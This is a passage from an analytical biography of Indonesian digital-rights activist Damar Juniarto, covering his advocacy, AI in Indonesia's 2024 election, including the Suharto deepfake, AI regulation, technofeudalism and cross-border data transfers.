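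Damar would reply that he was describing a direction. The essay's subtitle calls digital authoritarianism "looming". In the same month, *Internet watchdog warns Indonesia heading towards digital authoritarianism* (Mantalean, 2022) reported that SAFEnet placed the country halfway between "alert" and "critical". Damar had also argued in December 2020 that elected populists with broad support, rather than armies, now lead democratic decline. That is a good reason to worry about a country that still holds free elections. But a claim about direction is hard to test, because a country can head towards authoritarianism for years without getting there.

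The term also puts the state at the centre, although Damar himself says that politicians and businesspeople use the ITE Law against their critics. *How Indonesia's expanding cyberspace has become an oligarchic playground to entrench power*, an article in Melbourne Asia Review, instead attributes the rise of Widodo and his successor, Prabowo Subianto, as digital populists to oligarchic power. That account better explains the private money behind buzzers. It also fits the fact that Widodo was a target of online disinformation in the 2014 and 2019 elections.

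### Regional coalitions and the United Nations

SAFEnet's members were still all in Indonesia, so most of its regional work went through partners. It belonged to the ASEAN Regional Coalition to #StopDigitalDictatorship, which activists from across Southeast Asia founded in 2020. The coalition names its opponents as authoritarian governments and "complicit tech companies" in Manushya Foundation's *Dawn of Digital Dictatorship*, a report on the use of laws against online speech. The coalition also wants to "decolonize" digital rights, a theme Damar took up in his later work. "Dictatorship" describes Vietnam, a one-party state that imprisons bloggers, better than it describes Indonesia, but a regional campaign needs one name for very different governments.

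Damar was also an adviser to DigitalReach, which studies how technology affects human rights in Southeast Asia. He cites its audit of PeduliLindungi in both 2022 articles. The biography below the EngageMedia essay discloses the connection. Citizen Lab found similar problems with the app, so the argument does not depend on DigitalReach alone. The biography also lists his honours from the Press Council and Rest of World. Neither is an activist group, which suggests that his reputation had spread beyond the movement.

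SAFEnet also took its complaints to the United Nations. With APC and EngageMedia, it wrote the *Joint stakeholder contribution* for Indonesia's Universal Periodic Review, in which other governments examine a country's human rights record every few years. The three groups assessed what Indonesia had done about the recommendations from its 2017 review, focusing on free expression, the protection of human rights defenders, violence against women and misinformation.

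In a separate submission, SAFEnet (2022) objected that a draft Criminal Code would bring back the offence of insulting the president, which the Constitutional Court had annulled in 2006. The review can only result in recommendations, so SAFEnet still had to persuade Indonesian lawmakers. Parliament passed the code in December 2022 with the offence still in it.

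## Work on AI, disinformation and democracy after SAFEnet

Damar's interest in AI grew out of two older concerns, personal data and election disinformation. In his 2019 interview on the data protection bill, he had raised Cambridge Analytica's use of personal data to influence voters, and he had spent years criticising buzzers. Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, linked the two concerns because a campaign could now cheaply produce messages for each group of voters.

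Indonesian campaigns were doing this by early 2024. Yose Rizal, a political consultant, told Reuters that his app Pemilu.AI used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to write "hyper-local" campaign strategies and speeches, according to The Star's *Generative AI faces major test in election* (2024).

### The 2024 election

Damar discussed Pemilu.AI in *AI in the 2024 Indonesian election* (Juniarto, 2024), an opinion piece that The Jakarta Post published four days before the vote on 14 February. He also described campaign posters on which AI had made politicians look younger and more attractive. He mainly criticized a December 2023 circular in which the communications minister urged businesses using AI to uphold nine values, including transparency and accountability. Because compliance was voluntary, he argued, nobody would deal with violations promptly or thoroughly. He preferred the European Union's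 effort to distinguish permitted uses of AI from prohibited ones.

Reuters' reporting supports his doubts about voluntary rules. OpenAI published a ban on using its tools for political campaigning in January 2024, but nine senior campaign staffers told Reuters that many of the AI tools used in the election ran on OpenAI's technology. OpenAI replied that an initial review had found "no evidence" of its tools being used in the election.

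Damar was less accurate when he wrote that no one had objected to the altered posters. The Concerned Team for Election Advocacy had already asked the Constitutional Court, in a case registered in 2023, to stop candidates from using heavily manipulated images of themselves.

The most famous AI video of the campaign was a deepfake (audio, video or an image made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen) of Suharto, who had been dead for 16 years. Erwin Aksa, a deputy chairman of the Golkar party, posted it in early January. In the video, Suharto invited people to vote for Golkar, the party that had supported his rule. It had at least 4.5 million views within days, according to BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign*. Some users called it immoral. Wasisto Raharjo Djati, a political researcher at the National Research and Innovation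 Agency, thought the use of AI in the campaign was "still reasonable" but wanted special rules for the future.

A "made with AI" label, which the Association for Elections and Democracy had proposed for all such content, would have changed little, because few viewers can have believed that Suharto was alive. The video used a dictator's face and voice to make his party attractive, including to voters too young to remember him. A fake video of President Widodo speaking Mandarin, which spread in late 2023, was closer to ordinary disinformation. It fed an old rumour that he served China's interests, and the communications ministry had to deny that it was real.

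The journalist Zacharias Szumer interviewed Damar in 2024 for *Dead Deepfake Dictators and Declining Digi-optimism in Indonesia*, an essay in the Australian magazine Arena. Szumer argues that the internet has strengthened entrenched interests, though many had hoped it would weaken them. The Suharto video fits his argument, since an established party used a new technology to promote itself through a former ruler. But the internet also helped Prita's supporters organise, and in 2024 young voters could use Bijak Memilih, an independent site that compared parties and listed corruption cases among their members. Digital tools probably give the most help to those who can pay for them, but they also help others.

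In a column for the newspaper Koran Tempo that June, Damar wrote that 2024 was the first time anyone had used generative AI on a large scale in Indonesian politics. *Urgensi Pengaturan Penggunaan Artificial Intelligence dalam Undang-Undang Pemilu* (Hadi and Gandryani, 2025), a legal study in parliament's law journal, cites the column. The study's main example is the winning candidate, Prabowo Subianto, a former general whose team used image generators such as Midjourney to turn him into a chubby, cuddly cartoon for billboards, shirts and stickers.

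There is good evidence for the scale of the AI images' use, but not for their effect on the result. Hadi and Gandryani write that the images contributed to Prabowo's victory, and they cite about 19 billion TikTok views for the hashtag #Prabowo. That number includes every kind of video about him. Prabowo also had the sitting president's son as his running mate, so it is very hard to say how many votes the AI images won him.

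Damar had opened his February piece with Hannah Arendt's warning that constant lying destroys people's sense of what is real. *Deepfakes and Selective Belief* (Muhtadi and Wihardja, 2024), a survey-based paper for Singapore's ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, found preliminary evidence that partisanship affected which deepfakes Indonesian voters saw and which they believed. If that is right, the problem is somewhat different, because a deepfake mostly hardens opinions that people already hold, though this can still do damage. *Elites vs. Ordinary People*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, says a fake video of the finance minister helped fuel the protests of August 2025 because it matched what people already felt about the elite and their own finances.

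The Constitutional Court ruled on the posters in January 2025. Candidates' photos must now be original, recent and free of excessive manipulation with AI. The ruling leaves "excessive" open to argument. It covers pictures of the candidates themselves, so it would probably not have stopped Golkar from using Suharto's likeness.

Hadi and Gandryani found that the election law had no provisions on AI, which left the election commission and the supervisory agency struggling to act. They want a general AI law as well as a revised election law. Parliament has started revising the election law. On 5 October 2026, a committee working on the bill named AI among ten strategic issues and set a deadline of the end of December for a draft, as Liputan6 reported in *Panja RUU Pemilu Bahas 10 Isu Strategis, Termasuk Penggunaan AI* (2026). Republika singled out AI interference in its headline, *Panja RUU Pemilu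 Soroti Intervensi AI dalam Pemilu* (2026). Almost three years after Damar's article, the issue is at least on the agenda for the 2029 election.

Binding rules against deceptive AI content could, if badly drafted, give officials another way to prosecute satire, a risk Damar knows better than most people. In May 2025 police used the ITE Law to arrest an art student in Bandung over an apparently AI-made meme of Prabowo and Widodo kissing. To avoid that risk, a rule would have to apply mainly to campaigns and companies and define deception narrowly.

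### PIKAT and the other roles

Damar founded PIKAT (Pusat Inovasi Kecerdasan Artifisial dan Teknologi untuk Demokrasi) in the year of the election. Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of technology projects with a public purpose, lists it as an active research centre in Jakarta, founded in 2024. The entry, last changed in March 2026, lists no staff or publications. Reuters describes PIKAT as monitoring AI safety in Indonesia. Both Reuters and the organisers of a 2025 conference session named only Damar as its representative. PIKAT may well have other researchers, but it is known publicly mostly through him, whereas SAFEnet had named teams and annual reports by 2019.

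Damar also says he takes part in KONDISI, an Indonesian research group on digital disinformation, teaches at UPN Veteran Jakarta, a state university, and sits on the board of Amnesty International Indonesia. Amnesty's counts of ITE Law cases were useful for checking SAFEnet's, but those from his time on the board are not fully independent of him.

Damar's last role is on KTP2JB, the committee on platform responsibility for quality journalism. It was set up under a 2024 presidential regulation that requires large platforms to support news publishers, for instance through paid licences or a share of revenue. Damar had attacked the government's earlier regulation of platforms because it let officials order the removal of vaguely defined content. Supporting the 2024 regulation is consistent with that criticism, because making platforms pay for news is a different kind of intervention. Still,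 the committee was created by presidential regulation, so it needs some independence from the government to keep the money from influencing coverage.

### Risks that are not fully mapped

In May 2025 Damar argued in a column for Tempo that the risks of AI had not yet been fully mapped. As an example, he cited Meta AI, the chatbot built into WhatsApp and Facebook, which had given a private person's phone number to someone else.

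One case cannot show how common the problem is, but it does show why such risks are hard to map. The person whose number is given out gets the same calls whichever of two causes is responsible. A chatbot might give out a real number that was in its training data or on a web page it searched, which would be a failure of data protection. It might also generate a plausible string of digits that happens to be somebody's number. That would be a factual error that accidentally invades someone's privacy, and deleting the person's data would not prevent it, because the company may never have held the data.

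Two months later, a group of Indonesian organisations published *Kertas Posisi Masyarakat Sipil* (Pamungkas, kristin and Desyana, 2025), a position paper on the government's AI plans. It covers risks to journalism, children, people with disabilities, women and gender minorities, and freedom of expression, among others. Several of its examples involve systems that work worse for some people than for others. Chatbots tend to give poorer answers in languages other than English. Women who work through apps in Indonesia are often suspended, partly because the apps' biometric checks are worse at recognising them.

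Pamungkas and colleagues also write that generative AI is safe to use only if its mistakes do no harm and the user can tell whether an answer is right. In the phone number case, the user usually cannot tell that a number is wrong until a stranger answers. SAFEnet, ICT Watch and AJI are among the paper's 17 listed contributors, but PIKAT is not.

Most of the risks Damar has addressed involve people or companies using AI badly today: deceptive campaigning, leaked personal data, weak rules and dependence on foreign platforms. In these columns, interviews and talks, he does not say whether he thinks people could lose control of advanced AI. He may consider it unlikely, or may never have been asked about it in Indonesia, where the public debate has mostly been about elections, data and investment.

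### Chips, skills and the national roadmap

Damar has also questioned what Indonesia can gain from AI. In July 2025 he told Reuters that the country was not ready to be an AI developer, because it lacked infrastructure such as chips and its workforce lacked AI skills. Free Malaysia Today's *Indonesia targets foreign investment with new AI roadmap* includes his comment alongside the case for the roadmap from Nezar Patria, the deputy minister of communications and digital affairs.

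Nezar said the roadmap would guide AI developers on the Indonesian market, including on infrastructure and computing clusters, and would show investors how sectors such as health and agriculture could use AI. Microsoft had already promised US$1.7 billion for cloud services and AI. Nvidia had supplied chips to the telecoms company Indosat and worked with the technology company GoTo on a language model. Boston Consulting Group forecast that AI would add 2.3% to 3.1% to the GDP of Southeast Asian countries by 2027, with the largest absolute gain in Indonesia.

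The two men disagree less than the article might suggest. Damar described the country's position in 2025, and a shortage of chips is a reason to look for investors. It is less clear what Indonesia would gain from the investment. Most of the forecast gains could come from using AI developed in other countries, and hosting a foreign company's data centre would not by itself make Indonesia a developer of AI. It could also deepen the dependence that worries Damar. Training people would do more to reduce the skills gap, and the task force that drafted the roadmap had a working group on talent.

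Nezar acknowledged the risks of misinformation, data leaks and intellectual property violations, but did not explain how the roadmap would deal with them. Pamungkas and colleagues wanted legally binding rules combined with voluntary self-assessment by companies, and a way for people to get compensation when a company is negligent. SAFEnet, ICT Watch and EngageMedia took part in four of the task force's seven working groups, including those on ethics and policy.

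Reuters called the roadmap Indonesia's first national AI strategy, although a government agency had published one in 2020. The ministry released a white paper for consultation in August 2025 and planned to follow it with presidential regulations on the roadmap and on AI ethics. The status of those regulations in late 2026 is unclear. Hadi and Gandryani wrote in November 2025 that Indonesia still had no AI law, so the rules that Damar called too weak in February 2024 remained in place well over a year after the election.

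### Technofeudalism and decolonisation

The question of chips leads to a larger one about who owns the digital world, which Damar addressed in a May 2025 talk on technofeudalism and decolonising digital space. Technofeudalism is the thesis that large platforms now hold power like that of feudal lords because they control the digital spaces others depend on. Its best-known advocate is the Greek economist and politician Yanis Varoufakis. *Technofeudalism versus Total Capitalism*, published in American Affairs, reviews his book and two others on the subject.

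Varoufakis's argument starts with ownership. In an ordinary market, traders compete with each other for customers. On a site like Amazon, one company owns the whole marketplace, decides which products each customer sees, and takes a cut of every sale. Varoufakis calls that cut rent because the company earns it by controlling access rather than making the product. Users also improve the system for free whenever they search, post or buy. Sellers and users can leave, but they often have to give up their customers or contacts to do so.

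The critic Evgeny Morozov made a serious objection to this view in New Left Review in 2022. He argued that big technology companies still behave like capitalists because they invest enormous sums, compete with each other and develop new products, while a feudal lord could live off land without improving it. Capitalism has also always included monopoly, rent and seizure, so finding these in Silicon Valley does not show that a new system has replaced it. The boom in AI spending since then strengthens his case. If he is right, platforms can still have too much power, but the remedies would be familiar ones such as competition law, taxes and labour rights.

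The two halves of Damar's subject are also in some tension. In the theory of technofeudalism, platform power is a break with capitalism, while a history of colonialism shows how much has stayed the same. Bot Populi's *Racing Forward into the Past* mentions Varoufakis's term but stresses the continuities between the colonial nutmeg monopoly and today's digital economy. The Dutch East India Company enforced that monopoly in the Banda Islands, now part of Indonesia, so for Indonesians a distant company that controls trade resembles colonial rule more than medieval Europe.

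Damar had spoken about decolonisation a few months earlier at RightsCon, a large annual conference on digital rights. According to Manushya Foundation's *#DecolonizeTheInternet* (2025), he talked about making decolonisation a real fight for justice and not just an academic debate. The session also introduced *A Post-Western Digital Rights Manifesto* (2025), in which Manushya Foundation calls for technology to become a commons that people govern for themselves. Damar's appearance at the session does not mean he accepts everything in the manifesto.

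The government has adopted similar language. In ANTARA's *Indonesian official calls algorithm dominance new digital colonialism*, Nezar warns young people that algorithms shape how they think and trap them in filter bubbles. Nezar once chaired AJI, SAFEnet's partner in the Papua lawsuit, and may well be sincere. But officials can also use the idea of digital colonialism to justify more state control over platforms, including the removal orders that Damar opposed. Some of the powerful platforms are also Indonesian, such as Gojek, the Jakarta company that some motorcycle taxi drivers depend on for work.

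### Wiretaps and data flows

Two government agreements in mid-2025 raised the problem of who controls Indonesians' data, and Damar commented publicly on both subjects. In June the Attorney General's Office signed agreements with four telecoms operators that covered wiretapping equipment and access to communications records. Prosecutors said they needed these for law enforcement, such as tracing fugitives. The prosecution service's statute allows it to wiretap under a special law, but parliament had not yet passed that law. As in the Papua case, officials had acted without the specific legal basis that would have limited them.

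In July Indonesia and the United States announced the framework of a trade deal. Indonesia would recognise the United States as having adequate data protection, so that companies could move personal data there. Indonesian officials replied to critics that any transfer would still have to follow the 2022 data protection law. The law allows transfers to countries whose protection is at least as strong as Indonesia's, but trade negotiators were deciding whether the United States qualified before Indonesia had set up the data protection authority that the law requires.

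Damar's 2019 objection that the draft law treated personal data as a kind of property is stronger when data becomes part of a bargain over tariffs. Pamungkas and colleagues warn that unregulated transfers abroad could threaten state sovereignty. Keeping data in the country would not be enough to protect people, though. The wiretapping agreements and the Home Affairs Ministry's earlier agreements on access to the population register were entirely domestic.
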